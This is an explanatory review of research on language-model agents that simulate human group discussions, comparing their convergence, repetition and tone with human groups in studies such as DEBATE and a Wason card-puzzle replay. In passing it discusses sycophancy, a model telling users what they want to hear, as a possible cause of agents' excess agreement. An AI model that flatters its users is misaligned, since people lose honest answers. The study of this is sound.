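# How well aligned language model agents reproduce human group discussion

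## Simulated group discussions and the models that take part in them

A simulated group discussion is a conversation in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, plays every participant. Researchers give each copy of the model a person to play, let the copies discuss a question, and record each one's final position. Many treat the outcome as evidence about people, such as how often a group would reach agreement or whether a lone dissenter would hold out. Can such agents stand in for a group of people talking, and does training a model to behave well make it worse at this?

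The second question arises because developers train chatbots to be helpful and pleasant, while people in groups often refuse to give way, talk past each other or lose interest. A model trained to please its user may also be agreeable with other agents. This is plausible, but checking it takes two comparisons. Comparing simulated groups with human groups on the same task measures the gap between them. To get some idea of how much the training contributed, researchers can compare a model with its own earlier version from before that training. In their critical review of the field, *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) say that such training may push models towards conventional answers, but that this still needs direct testing.

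### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

Every chatbot of this kind starts out as a text predictor. Its developers collect an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjust the model's internal numbers until it assigns high probability to the word, or fragment of a word, that comes next. A model at this stage is called a *base model*. Given the opening of a forum quarrel, it will tend to continue the quarrel, with insults, because that is how such pages continue. Taillandier and colleagues point out that Western and English-language sources are heavily overrepresented in the training text.

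Next comes instruction tuning, in which developers train the model on instructions paired with good replies, so that it answers a request instead of continuing the text. In preference training, human or machine raters compare replies to the same prompt, and developers train the model to give the sort of reply that raters pick, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Safety training teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests and avoid abuse, largely by applying the same techniques to different examples. Developers mix and repeat these steps and seldom publish the details, so it is hard to trace a commercial chatbot's habits to any one step. *Post-training* means all the training after text prediction, and an *aligned model* is one that has been through it.

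"Aligned" has a second meaning in this literature. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from the discussions of 697 four-person American groups, describes moving a model's simulated opinions closer to those of real participants as improving its "alignment". A model can be well aligned in the training sense and still simulate people poorly, which is the possibility at issue here. *Fidelity* is a clearer word for how closely simulated behaviour matches measured human behaviour, including how much it varies from person to person.

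The term "base model" is similarly confusing. Chuang and colleagues use it for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct because they started their own further training from that model. But it had already been post-trained, as the "Instruct" in its name indicates, so when they report that the "base model" agrees too readily, they are describing an aligned model.

### One discussion, step by step

Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, used a public collection of online discussions in which small groups tackle the Wason card puzzle. Participants see four cards with letters or numbers on them and a rule, typically that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. They must pick the cards that need turning over to test the rule. For that rule, the answer is the vowels and the odd numbers. Shao built simulated doubles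 of 100 of these groups, with one agent per person. A simulation in which every agent starts from the recorded traits or answer of a real participant is called a *replay*.

The program begins by writing each agent's persona. In Shao's replay, the persona consists of an alias, the four cards, the rule, and the selection that the real participant made before the discussion. The agent does not get the correct answer or anybody else's selection. In two of the three versions of the experiment, the program also instructs the agent to reason from its assigned selection and defend it. The assigned selection matters because current models solve this puzzle far more often than people do, so an agent free to solve it would often do better than its human counterpart. Chuang and colleagues instead supply demographic details, the person's initial opinion, and the person's own written reasons for it. Baltaji,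 Hemmatian and Varshney (2024), in *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration*, assigned a nationality to each agent, using the older model GPT-3.5, and dropped agents whose first answers did not fit survey results from that country.

The model retains nothing between calls, so the program has to paste the conversation so far into every prompt. This shared transcript is the only information an agent has about the others.

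The simulations differ in how they decide who speaks. Shao's program goes round the group in an order that varies between runs, and each agent may post a short message or pass. Baltaji and colleagues use an automated chat manager to choose the speaker. *DEBATE* doesn't need to choose speakers, because people and agents alike talk in pairs and take turns, until each has met the other three members once.

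The model receives the chosen agent's prompt and writes a reply one token at a time, drawing each token at random from the probabilities it has computed. Two runs of the same discussion therefore come out differently, and Shao ran every group three times under each condition. The prompt may also prescribe the form of the reply. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026) instructs an agent to listen to its opponent's argument and "decide if you maintain your opinion or change it", then to declare that it accepts, rejects or ignores the argument. This makes changes of mind easy to count, but it also prompts the agent to consider changing its mind in every exchange, which ordinary conversation does not do.

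After an agent replies, the program updates the memory. In the simplest setup, it only adds the new message to the transcript. In one of Shao's conditions, it also restates the agent's original selection at the top of each turn. *Beyond Static Responses* (Haase and Pokutta, 2025) describes more elaborate setups in which agents draw on searchable databases or structured records of what they have learned.

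The cycle repeats until a stopping rule ends it. Shao's discussions stop when the agents' selections have agreed for two rounds in a row, when every agent passes, or when the group reaches 25 messages, the median for human groups. The program then asks each agent for an answer that the others will not see. Baltaji and colleagues ask privately before and after the discussion to distinguish agents that changed their answers from those that only agreed in public.

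Chuang and colleagues simulate discussions in two ways, and the results are not interchangeable. In the easier version, the agent reads the real human conversation up to a given point and writes only the next message. In what they call full dynamics simulation, the agents add their own messages to the transcript after a shared human starting point, so an oddity in one reply becomes part of what every agent reads next. Errors are larger in this second version, but anyone hoping to replace human participants would have to use it, because without a human group there is no human transcript.

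### Who runs these simulations

Psychologists and other social scientists are the main users of simulated group discussions. Baltaji and colleagues observe that group experiments with people are expensive and hard to schedule, especially when the design calls for a particular mix of nationalities. They also hope that simulations could help diplomatic teams rehearse negotiations, let legislators test what objections a bill will meet, and support wargaming. They consider having a chatbot run a discussion among diverse agents before it answers, so that the answer reflects more than one culture's view. Haase and Pokutta arrange systems on six levels, from a single model that classifies or summarises text up to large artificial populations in which norms might form and spread. Small discussion groups are one level below the top.

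Interest in combining language models with social simulation has grown fast. Taillandier and colleagues searched one bibliographic database in August 2026 for such work since 2023 and found 1,266 records. The platforms they describe range from 25 agents in a small virtual town to more than 10,000 in a simulated city. They see value in using language models for training games and role-play, where a plausible conversation is enough. They accept simulations as a way to generate hypotheses if the results hold when the prompt is reworded and the model is changed. For explaining social behaviour, they would allow language models only as components of a simulation with explicit, inspectable rules. They consider precise forecasts, such as election predictions, unsupported.

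Engineers also have agents debate mathematics or programming problems because the debate can improve the answer. Quick agreement on the right solution is a success there, but it may be a failure when the purpose is to learn how people would have argued.

### What human groups do

Human groups do not always reason well, so a faithful simulation has to reproduce their failures as well as their successes. Social psychologists have been measuring both for seventy years.

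The best-known result concerns conformity. Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, seated one unsuspecting student with a group of others, usually seven to nine, and asked everyone to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. On 12 of the 18 rounds the others, following instructions, all gave the same plainly wrong answer. The 123 students tested this way erred on 36.8 per cent of those rounds, while students judging alone erred less than 1 per cent of the time. Most answers were still correct, and about a quarter of the students never went along with the group, while a similar share went along on eight or more rounds. Asch stressed this resistance, but textbooks mostly leave it out. According to the magazine The Psychologist, a review of 20 textbooks found none that mentioned that 95 per cent of participants defied the majority at least once. Researchers who build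 simulations have also taken up a related finding, cited by Baltaji and colleagues, that the pressure to conform falls sharply once the dissenter has a single ally. A simulation can reproduce Asch's result only if some lone dissenters give in and others do not.

A minority can also influence a majority. In 1969 Serge Moscovici, Elisabeth Lage and Martine Naffrechoux had groups of six name the colour of a series of blue slides, with two of the six secretly working for the experimenters. *Minority Influence* (Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues, 2016) reports that when the two called every slide green, the other four said "green" in 8.42 per cent of their answers, against 0.25 per cent in groups without them. When the two said "green" only two thirds of the time, the figure was 1.25 per cent. The effect was therefore small and depended on consistency. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) summarised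 the study as showing that the minority influenced private responses as well as public ones. When tested alone afterwards on colours shading from blue to green, people who had sat with the consistent pair started to say "green" earlier. In a follow-up experiment, a consistent majority drew far more "green" answers in public, about 40 per cent, but did not change answers on the private colour test. Later researchers disputed how different the two kinds of influence are, but the experiments remain a good reason to ask simulated participants privately what they think.

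Group discussion also often fails to pool what people know. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose a student president from three candidates. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points to four each for B and C. In one condition, each student read only two of A's good points but all four of B's. Each group held the full list between them, so discussion should have shown that A was best, but the groups tended to choose whichever candidate most members had favoured at the start. When every member had all the information, groups chose A 83 per cent of the time, according to an account from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong.

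Stasser and Titus explain this as biased sampling. People mention only some of what they know, and they favour points that support their existing preference. Facts that everyone knows are also more likely to come up, because any member can mention them. If each member of a four-person group has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to one person comes up 30 per cent of the time, while a fact known to all four comes up 76 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁴).

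The last finding concerns the accuracy of crowds. The average of many independent guesses is often close to the truth because the errors cancel. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested what happens when the guesses are no longer independent. They had 144 students in Zurich estimate quantities such as the length of the Swiss–Italian border five times each, and paid them only for accuracy. Between rounds, each student saw the group's average guess on two of the six questions, everyone's individual guesses on another two, and nothing on the remaining two. When students saw the others' guesses, their own guesses became considerably more similar and they grew more confident, but the group's error did not fall significantly.

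This happens because the squared error of a group's average always equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their guesses. Suppose the true value is 10 and two people guess 6 and 16. Their average, 11, has a squared error of 1, which is the members' average squared error of 26 minus a variance of 25. If both people then change their guesses to 11, each is closer to the truth, but the group's squared error is still 1. The evidence on how often real groups behave like this is less settled than the title of the Zurich study implies. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* describes the research as conflicting, with some experiments finding that exchanging estimates makes groups more accurate.

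### Measuring agreement and repetition

The crudest measure of agreement is *full consensus*, meaning that every member of a group gives the same final answer, right or wrong. The measured rate depends on how final answers are recorded and whose are counted. In the human discussions that Shao replayed, about a fifth of participants never posted a message, and the records carry forward the last selection each person made. By those records, 24.0 per cent of the 100 groups ended in full consensus. Counting only people who posted at least once raises the figure to 57.0 per cent, and using only the answers that people submitted gives 52.0 per cent. In the 45 groups where everybody posted, it is 51.1 per cent. Agents, by contrast, must all give a final answer. Simulated groups reached consensus more often than human ones on all of these counts, but reporting only the first would make the gap look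 much bigger than it is.

For opinions on a scale, Chuang and colleagues use the *change in spread*: the standard deviation of the group's opinions after the discussion minus the standard deviation before it. A negative number means that opinions drew together. Suppose four people start at 1, 2, 5 and 6 on a scale from 1 (certainly disagree) to 6 (certainly agree). Their mean is 3.5, the squared distances from it add up to 17, and dividing by four and taking the square root gives a population standard deviation of 2.06. If they finish at 2, 3, 4 and 5 the mean has not moved, but the squared distances now add up to 5 and the standard deviation is 1.12. The change in spread is −0.94. That is a lot of convergence; the human groups in *DEBATE* averaged −0.10 on their private opinions. (Dividing by three, as the sample version of the formula does, would give −1.09 for the same four people, so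 figures from different papers are comparable only if the formula is the same.)

The two measures can give different results. The group in the example converged strongly but still ended with four different answers, while a group that starts at 3, 3, 4 and 4 and finishes with everyone on 3 reaches full consensus with a change in spread of only −0.5. Change in spread also doesn't show who moved where, so it would be zero if the members at the two ends of a group swapped opinions.

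To compare the content of messages, which neither measure captures, researchers often use *cosine similarity* between utterances. A separate text-encoding model turns each message into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that messages with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), for instance, have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. A high average across a discussion suggests that participants are repeating one another, though two people arguing opposite sides in much the same vocabulary can also score high. Since scores also depend on the encoding model, a simulated group's score means little without scores for human groups on the same topic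 from the same encoder.

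## How far simulated groups agree

Groups of aligned agents usually finish a discussion in more agreement than the human groups they simulate, which researchers call *over-convergence*. The best evidence comes from two replays of human discussions, *DEBATE* and Shao's simulation of the Wason card puzzle. Both found over-convergence, but its size depends heavily on the model and on how the researchers count agreement among people. A few other studies found agents that conceded less than people did, or disagreed more.

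### Early observations

Engineers noticed that agents agree easily before anyone had compared them closely with people. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), agents argued over their answers for several rounds and generally settled on a shared one. Prompts that made agents more stubborn about their own solutions led to longer debates and better final answers. The paper calls the agents "relatively 'agreeable'" and suggests in passing that instruction tuning or training on human feedback may be the reason. Later researchers have tried to check this explanation.

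In *Testing the Limits of Large Language Models in Debating Humans*, Flamino, Modi and colleagues (2024) had people and agents play the same debating game. Each game had six players, who were all students, all agents or three of each. They had an hour to discuss, in one-to-one text chats, which of four diets best combines nutrition with concern for the climate. Players earned one point for each opponent they converted and three for ending the game with the most popular choice. The agents ran on GPT-4 and Llama 2, and the students did not learn until after the game that agents had taken part.

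Over 37 games, the agents' odds of switching sides after a conversation were 6.1 times those of the students. Much of that difference arose because the agents were bad at persuading students, who changed their minds in 4 of 134 cases after talking to an agent, compared with 32 of 250 after talking to another student in the all-human games. For a simulation that contains only agents, the relevant comparison is between agents talking to agents and people talking to people. In that comparison, the agents' odds of switching were about twice as high, and the uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap. The scoring also rewarded players for joining the majority, a reward that is seldom so open in ordinary discussions.

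### Opinions in four-person groups

*DEBATE* allows a closer comparison, because every simulated group has a human counterpart that started with the same opinions on the same topic. In the human sessions, each participant first rated a statement privately on a six-point scale of agreement and explained the rating. Participants then spent one round with each of the three other members of their group. In each round, both partners wrote a short public post, like a tweet, and then chatted for four minutes. At the end, everyone rated the statement privately again. The 107 statements range from "Angels are real" to "Incomes should be made more equal", and Chuang and colleagues chose them because Americans disagree about them.

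The researchers recruited 2,832 people and kept 2,788, in 697 complete groups. They divided these groups in two different ways, each time using most of them to train the models further and the rest for testing. One test set has 132 groups and covers nearly all the topics, while the other has 196 groups and covers only 32 topics. The comparisons below use only the test groups. The table gives the average change in spread for people and for three models before any further training. More negative numbers mean more convergence.

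| Test set and type of opinion | People | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-4B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 groups, public posts | −0.085 | −0.179 | −0.326 | −0.348 |
| 132 groups, private ratings | −0.096 | −0.345 | −0.579 | −0.476 |
| 196 groups, public posts | −0.113 | −0.101 | −0.458 | −0.556 |
| 196 groups, private ratings | −0.081 | −0.468 | −0.673 | −0.624 |

In private, agents from all three models converged more than people did on both test sets. In the first set, the Llama agents' ratings converged about three and a half times as much as people's, and the other two models' ratings converged even more. The results for public posts are less consistent. Llama's posts converged about twice as much as people's in the first set and slightly less than people's in the second. Someone who looked only at Llama's public posts on those 32 topics would have concluded that the simulation was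 about right.

The agents converged more in private than in public, which is odd because people can go along with a group in public while keeping their own view in private. The agents' pattern may partly reflect how Chuang and colleagues measured the two kinds of opinion. Each agent chose its private rating from six labels, while another model, gpt-5-mini, read the agent's public post and assigned the label. gpt-5-mini matched human labels about 90 per cent of the time, but it may still give a heavily qualified post a different label from the one the agent would pick if forced to choose.

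The main result also held when human annotators replaced the labelling model for 20 of the groups. The spread of private opinions fell by 0.11 among people and 0.33 among Llama agents, and the spread of posts fell by 0.12 and 0.24. The result held, too, when spread was measured as the distance between the highest and lowest private rating instead of the standard deviation. In a sample of 39 groups, this distance shrank by an average of 0.08 points among people and 0.69 among agents. Chuang and colleagues also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. Llama's private opinions converged strongly both at a temperature of 0, where the model always takes the most probable word, and at 1, where it samples much more freely.

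Memory made a bigger difference. When the researchers removed an agent's initial private opinion and first post from its prompt, the change in the spread of private opinions within groups of gpt-4o-mini agents went from −0.32 to −0.59. These agents stay apart partly because their prompts keep repeating their initial views.

The simulated groups also moved in a different direction. In the sample of 39 groups, people's private ratings fell by 0.36 points on average, so discussion left them more sceptical of the statements, while the agents' ratings rose by 0.14. Agents who started at either end of the scale moved towards the middle more often than people did.

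Errors in single conversations can be larger than the averages suggest. One participant thought that mainstream news organisations were biased and served their billionaire owners, certainly disagreed that they did a good job, and still called them very biased in the final round. The Llama agent playing this person announced "a change of heart" and finished at the opposite end of the scale. Across the first test set, the Llama agents' final private ratings differed from those of their human counterparts by an average of 1.8 points on a scale five points long.

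Agents may agree too much because of how they respond to individual partners. People in *DEBATE* tended to move towards the view of the first person they met. The Llama agents did so more consistently, and the models that converged most also showed this tendency most strongly. This correlation does not show that following a partner causes the excess agreement, but it suggests that the problem starts in single conversations and does not require a group majority.

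The Llama model in these comparisons is instruction-tuned, although the paper labels it "base". The results therefore measure the gap between aligned agents and people, but not how much of that gap post-training caused. The models in the table are also small, with four to eight billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and the human sessions lasted only half an hour.

### The card puzzle

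Unlike most statements in *DEBATE*, the Wason puzzle has an agreed answer, so Shao could check whether groups agreed and whether they agreed on the right cards. The 100 human groups come from DeliData, a public collection of 500. Shao used the other 400 to adjust the simulation and registered the plan before running the test. The agents ran on deepseek-v4-flash, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in both chat mode, where it replies directly, and reasoning mode, where it first works through the problem at length. The main results come from the version of the experiment in which agents were told to defend their assigned selections and reminded of them at every turn.

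Simulated groups reached full consensus 86.0 per cent of the time in chat mode and 96.0 per cent in reasoning mode. Human groups did so between 24 and 57 per cent of the time, depending on how the scoring treats silent members. Suppose three members settle on the same two cards, while the fourth, who started with a different choice, never posts. The group counts as divided if the fourth member's original choice stands, but as unanimous if only those who posted count. Of the 100 groups, 55 had silent members.

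Agents hardly ever stay silent, so the fairest comparison uses the 45 groups in which every person spoke. In those groups, 51.1 per cent of the human discussions ended in full consensus, compared with 85.2 per cent of the chat-mode replays and 95.6 per cent of the reasoning-mode replays. The gap is 34 percentage points for chat mode (95 per cent confidence interval about 19 to 49) and 44 points for reasoning mode (about 30 to 59). A comparison with the answers people submitted, which covers 98 groups, gives almost identical gaps.

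Shao chose these two comparisons after seeing the results. The registered test compared all 100 groups using the 24 per cent figure and produced gaps of 62 and 72 points. The later comparisons gave smaller gaps, so Shao probably did not choose them to strengthen the result. The choice also limits the finding, because the 45 groups averaged 3.2 members, compared with 4.4 in the rest, and the gap could be different in larger groups.

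Three further experiments tested possible explanations. In the first, discussions ran to their full length even if everyone already agreed, in case the stopping rule had ended some discussions during a brief agreement. In the second, Shao replaced the letters and numbers with the words maple, birch, lantern and candle, so that agents could not simply recall the famous answer. In the third, each agent worked through the full-length discussion without seeing what the others wrote. The table shows the percentage of all groups that reached full consensus, followed by the percentages that agreed on the right and the wrong cards.

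| Version | Chat mode | Reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 86.0 (54.0 right, 32.0 wrong) | 96.0 (84.0 right, 12.0 wrong) |
| No early stopping | 87.0 (55.0 right, 32.0 wrong) | 100.0 (88.3 right, 11.7 wrong) |
| Reworded cards | 80.0 (36.7 right, 43.3 wrong) | 98.7 (24.7 right, 74.0 wrong) |
| Other agents' messages hidden | 31.0 (26.3 right, 4.7 wrong) | 91.0 (91.0 right, 0 wrong) |

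The stopping rule made almost no difference. Rewording the cards barely changed how often the simulated groups agreed, but it greatly changed which answers they agreed on. In reasoning mode, nearly three quarters of the groups given the reworded cards agreed unanimously on a wrong answer. A researcher who used the original cards in reasoning mode would conclude that groups nearly always agree on the right answer, and one who used the reworded cards would conclude that they usually agree on a wrong one. Only 24 per cent of the human groups agreed at all, 11 per cent on the right cards and 13 per cent on wrong ones, by the rule that carries old selections forward.

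When agents could not see one another's messages, chat-mode consensus fell from 87 per cent to 31, below the human rate, so most of it depends on agents reading one another. Seeing the messages also raised the share of groups that agreed on a wrong answer from 4.7 to 32 per cent, as one would expect from agents that give way too easily. In reasoning mode, 91 per cent of groups reached the same answer without communicating, because each agent solved the puzzle correctly on its own. Only 11 per cent of the starting selections were correct, but by the end 85 per cent of the reasoning-mode agents had the right cards, compared with 33 per cent of the people.

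So excess agreement can arise without *sycophancy*, the tendency of a model to tell its user what the user wants to hear. When reasoning-mode agents changed their selections, 85.6 per cent of the changes went towards the correct cards and 37.5 per cent towards the current majority (a change can do both). Shao therefore warns against treating over-convergence as just a group version of sycophancy. Shao did not test the reworded cards with messages hidden, so it is unclear whether the agents all made the same mistake separately or led one another into it.

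Qwen3-14B, a model from a different company, gives weaker support than the gap Shao reports suggests. Groups of Qwen agents reached full consensus 65.7 per cent of the time, which is 41.7 points above the 24 per cent figure Shao uses for people. But 57 per cent of human groups agreed when only those who posted are counted, which reduces the gap to less than 9 points. Qwen's groups do look unlike human ones in another way, since 42 per cent of them agreed on a wrong answer.

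The newest model that played participants in these studies is deepseek-v4-flash. The results may not carry over to the stronger models released later in 2026, and the contrast between the two modes gives some reason to expect differences.

### Two models of opinion change

Social scientists' mathematical models of how opinions converge help to show what a gap in spread means. In the DeGroot model, from 1974, each person's next opinion is a weighted average of everyone's current opinions, including their own. The model is written x(t+1) = W x(t), where x(t) is the list of opinions at round t and each row of the table W holds the weights that one person gives to each member. The weights in a row add up to 1. If everyone gives some weight to everyone else, the group always ends in complete agreement, though stubborn members slow it down.

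The four people in the earlier example start at 1, 2, 5 and 6 (mean 3.5, standard deviation 2.06). If each of them moves a fraction s of the way to the mean, the new standard deviation is (1 − s) times the old one. This is a DeGroot model in which each person gives each of the others a weight of s/4 and puts the remaining weight on their own opinion. With s = 0.05, the opinions become 1.13, 2.08, 4.93 and 5.88, and the standard deviation changes by −0.10, which matches the average change in spread for people's private ratings in the first *DEBATE* test set. With s = 0.165, the opinions become 1.41, 2.25, 4.75 and 5.59, and the change is −0.34, which matches the figure for Llama agents.

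This is an illustration rather than an estimate, since real groups start from many different spreads and do not move so evenly. It does show that neither figure means a group has reached consensus, and that small differences matter in long simulations. Over three conversations, the two values of s correspond to moving about 1.7 and 5.8 per cent of the way to the mean each time. If both groups moved at these rates for 20 conversations, the first would keep 71 per cent of its original spread and the second 30 per cent.

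People do not in fact talk themselves into agreement on everything, and the Friedkin–Johnsen model, from 1990, is one way to account for this. It adds a permanent pull back towards each person's first opinion:

x(t+1) = S W x(t) + (I − S) x(1)

Here x(1) is the list of first opinions and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged. S holds a number between 0 and 1 for each person, called their *susceptibility*. Someone with a susceptibility of 0.6 forms 60 per cent of their next opinion from the weighted average of current opinions and 40 per cent from their own first opinion. If everyone has a susceptibility of 1, this is the DeGroot model again, while someone with a susceptibility of 0 never changes their opinion. If everyone has the same susceptibility and weighs all members equally, the spread settles at (1 − susceptibility) times its starting value. With a susceptibility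 of 0.6, the four people above would settle at a standard deviation of 0.82.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, fitted both models to agents. They gave five copies of the same language model different attitudes, from strongly positive to strongly negative, towards an invented person called Noah, and had them post messages for 20 rounds. A program scored how positive or negative each post was. Across the five language models tested, average susceptibility ranged from 0.82 for GPT-4o mini to 0.98 for Mistral Large. In the simplest case just described, groups with these susceptibilities would keep 18 and 2 per cent of their original spread, respectively.

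Those numbers need careful interpretation. The current opinions include the agent's own latest one, so a susceptibility of 0.82 does not mean that an agent takes 82 per cent of its opinion from others. It is also a different quantity from the fraction s in the earlier example. More seriously, the prompt in every round told the agents to "combine others' messages with your previous opinions", so an agent that ignored the group would have been disobeying its instructions. The study by He and colleagues had no human group discussing Noah under the same instructions. A person's tone can also soften without any change in what they think. The study shows that these agents are very open to influence under this prompt, but not how much more open they are than people.

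Chuang and colleagues fitted the human discussions with a version of the DeGroot model in which each person updates towards one partner per round. In the best fit, people gave their own previous public position a weight of 86 per cent and their partner's 14 per cent. For private opinions, the weight on their own position was 92 per cent. In the DeGroot fits by He and colleagues, agents gave their own previous opinion an average weight of only 14 to 34 per cent. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the gap is in the same direction as in the replay results.

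When Chuang and colleagues ran the model fitted to people forward on the first test set, the public change in spread was −0.37, which is more convergence than the Llama agents showed and more than four times what people showed. A likely reason is that the fitting procedure minimizes the error on each person's opinion, so the model captures the average pull towards a partner but leaves out unpredictable movement, some of which takes real people further apart. A simulator that gives everybody the typical response will therefore converge too much, even if it has no language and no training in politeness. This could also explain part of the language models' excess agreement.

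### Results that point the other way

In Shao's second experiment, agents replayed a classroom discussion and converged less than the students had. The 20 students, in a Japanese classroom, had discussed the ethics of using AI in hiring in five groups. The eight who had experience of looking for a job began with different views from the twelve who did not. The distance between the two sets' average ratings on five questions fell from 2.59 before the students had read anything on the topic to 0.60 after the discussion. In two versions of the replay, the agents closed only about a third as much of the distance as the students did. In the third version, which restated each agent's original position at every turn, they closed 64 per cent as much.

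With 20 students and one run per version, Shao has too little data for firm conclusions and presents the results as description only. In *DEBATE*, which had far more groups, agents over-converged even though the topics were mostly matters of opinion. This counts against a general rule that agents converge when there is a correct answer and hold their positions when there is none. The measures also differ, since the distance between experienced and inexperienced students can stay large while the members of each discussion group draw closer together.

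An older experiment also found agents moving less than people. In *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (Chuang, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT agents played Democrats and Republicans and estimated politically charged facts, such as the unemployment rate under a particular president. After each round, every agent saw the average guess of four others from its own party and could revise its own. In the original human experiment, two rounds of this reduced the groups' error by an amount equal to 33 per cent of the true value. In the best ChatGPT condition the reduction was 7.6 per cent, and it dropped to 1.1 per cent when the prompt asked the same agents to reason step by step. This measures accuracy, not agreement, so it does not contradict the replays, but it shows that agents do not always respond too strongly to their peers. The agents saw only a number, with no argument attached, which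 may have affected how far they moved.

Du, Rajivan and Gonzalez (2024), in *Large Language Models for Collective Problem-Solving*, found that GPT-4 agents voiced disagreement significantly more often than people did. They compared groups of agents with 28 human groups of two to four people on the Winter Survival Task, in which the survivors of an imaginary plane crash must agree on how to rank 15 salvaged items by importance. The agents often combined disagreement with a new proposal, and they finished the task in far fewer words.

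Simulated groups can disagree more during a discussion and still agree too much at the end. The final spread of opinion can't be used to check this here, because the task requires a single group ranking. The count of disagreements also includes brief ones, such as when an agent objects to the flashlight's rank and accepts a compromise one message later, and the labels came from a program that matched human annotators 72 per cent of the time. Even so, the result counts against any simple claim that aligned models avoid contradicting one another, since these agents did so without personas to defend, though it may not hold for topics other than camping equipment.

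The evidence on reasoning models is harder to reconcile. In *Towards Simulating Social Influence Dynamics with LLM-based Multi-agents*, Lin, Hsu and colleagues (2025) simulated an online forum in which agents with assigned personalities and positions posted for five rounds on questions such as whether governments should adopt strict environmental policies. They ran each discussion 25 times and calculated a *conformity rate*, the percentage of opportunities to change position that agents used to move towards the majority. Most ordinary models scored between 10 and 20 per cent. GPT-4o had the highest rate, at 19.45 per cent, while the reasoning model o1-mini scored 3.13 per cent, or less than one conforming change per discussion. Discussions between reasoning models also tended to end with some agents still strongly opposed.

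In Shao's replay, by contrast, agents agreed more in reasoning mode than in chat mode in every comparison. Both findings could be right. An agent that reasons at length about a logic puzzle will tend to abandon its persona's answer for one it considers correct, and other copies of the model will find the same one. Questions of environmental policy have no such answer, so the agent's reasoning may go into defending its assigned position instead. Neither study tested this explanation, and the two used different models.

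The conformity rate is also hard to interpret. An agent that already agrees with the majority cannot conform but is still counted as having the opportunity, so a low rate can mean independence or early agreement. Lin and colleagues had no human groups for comparison, so 3 per cent could be closer to human behaviour than 19 per cent or further from it. Results also vary between model families. Qwen2.5-72B, which is not a reasoning model, ended its discussions with supporters and opponents much more evenly balanced than other models of similar size did.

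## Repetition, pleasantness and the avoidance of conflict

A group's final answers reveal little about its discussion, since people may agree because someone made a good argument or because nobody bothered to object. Researchers who have measured simulated conversations often describe aligned agents as repetitive, cheerful and reluctant to argue. The measurements mostly support this for casual chat, but in disputes and political arguments some agents sound angrier or cruder than the people they simulate.

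### Chatrooms full of agents

*Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (Bian, Han and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed measurements of tone and repetition. Eight models held 4,000 conversations in chatrooms of two to eight agents. Three models came from OpenAI (GPT-4o, the reasoning model o3 and an older GPT-3.5 model), three from Meta's Llama family and two from DeepSeek, one of them a reasoning model. More than half of the topics were debate questions, such as whether national security requires government surveillance. The agents took turns in a fixed order, wrote two or three sentences at a time and could choose to stay silent. The researchers compared these conversations with about 19,500 between people, taken from two public collections, PersonaChat and TopicalChat.

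Two cosine similarities, calculated with the text encoder BERT, measured repetition. One compared each message with the message just before it, and the other compared it with the same speaker's previous message. Both were higher in simulated conversations than in human ones, for every model. The reasoning model o3 and the two DeepSeek models repeated themselves and each other slightly less than the other models did, but still more than people did. Similarity was highest on the debate questions, where one might have hoped for the most disagreement. It also rose as conversations went on.

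A second measure tracks how long early topics last. The program KeyBERT picks out the most important words in each message and gives each a weight. Bian and colleagues add up a word's weights over the whole conversation, divide by the number of messages, and credit the result to the message that introduced the word. If the first of 30 messages mentions a park and "park" has a weight of 0.5 in 12 messages, it scores 0.2. If the group drops the subject after three messages, it scores 0.05. Words from the first seven messages scored higher in simulated conversations than in human ones, except that words from the opening message did not score higher with the two reasoning models.

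The researchers measured tone with VADER, a program that looks up words in a list of positive and negative terms. Agents were more positive than people in every comparison except one, where o3 was indistinguishable from the people in TopicalChat. The researchers also used LIWC, a word-counting program. Agents used fewer words of disagreement and negation than people did, and although their tone was more positive, their language was less emotional and less informal.

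Bian and colleagues also asked the models to invent participants, and used another language model to sort them into the International Labour Organization's occupational groups. The resulting labels matched manual ones for 83 of 100 people. Professionals, a group that includes engineers and teachers, made up between 26.6 per cent (DeepSeek's reasoning model) and 62.2 per cent (Llama 4) of the invented participants, compared with 10.4 per cent of the world's workers. Workers in farming, forestry, fishing and elementary occupations such as labouring made up at most 6.4 per cent of the invented participants, compared with 40.2 per cent of the world's workers.

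The comparison with the whole world somewhat exaggerates the bias, because one would not expect farm workers and labourers to make up two fifths of an English-language chatroom. The bias may also have little to do with post-training. In a large collection of digitised books, professionals account for 52.2 per cent of mentions of occupations, and farm and elementary workers for 1.7 per cent. A model trained only to predict text could learn the same bias from such sources. Replays avoid this problem because they take the participants' details from real people.

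### How fair is the comparison with people?

Neither human collection contains group discussions. Both consist of conversations between two strangers who were doing a paid task and had nothing to decide. For PersonaChat, researchers paired crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, gave each a five-sentence character description, and asked them to chat in character. For TopicalChat, pairs of crowd workers received reading material, such as Wikipedia passages and newspaper articles, and had to talk for at least 20 turns.

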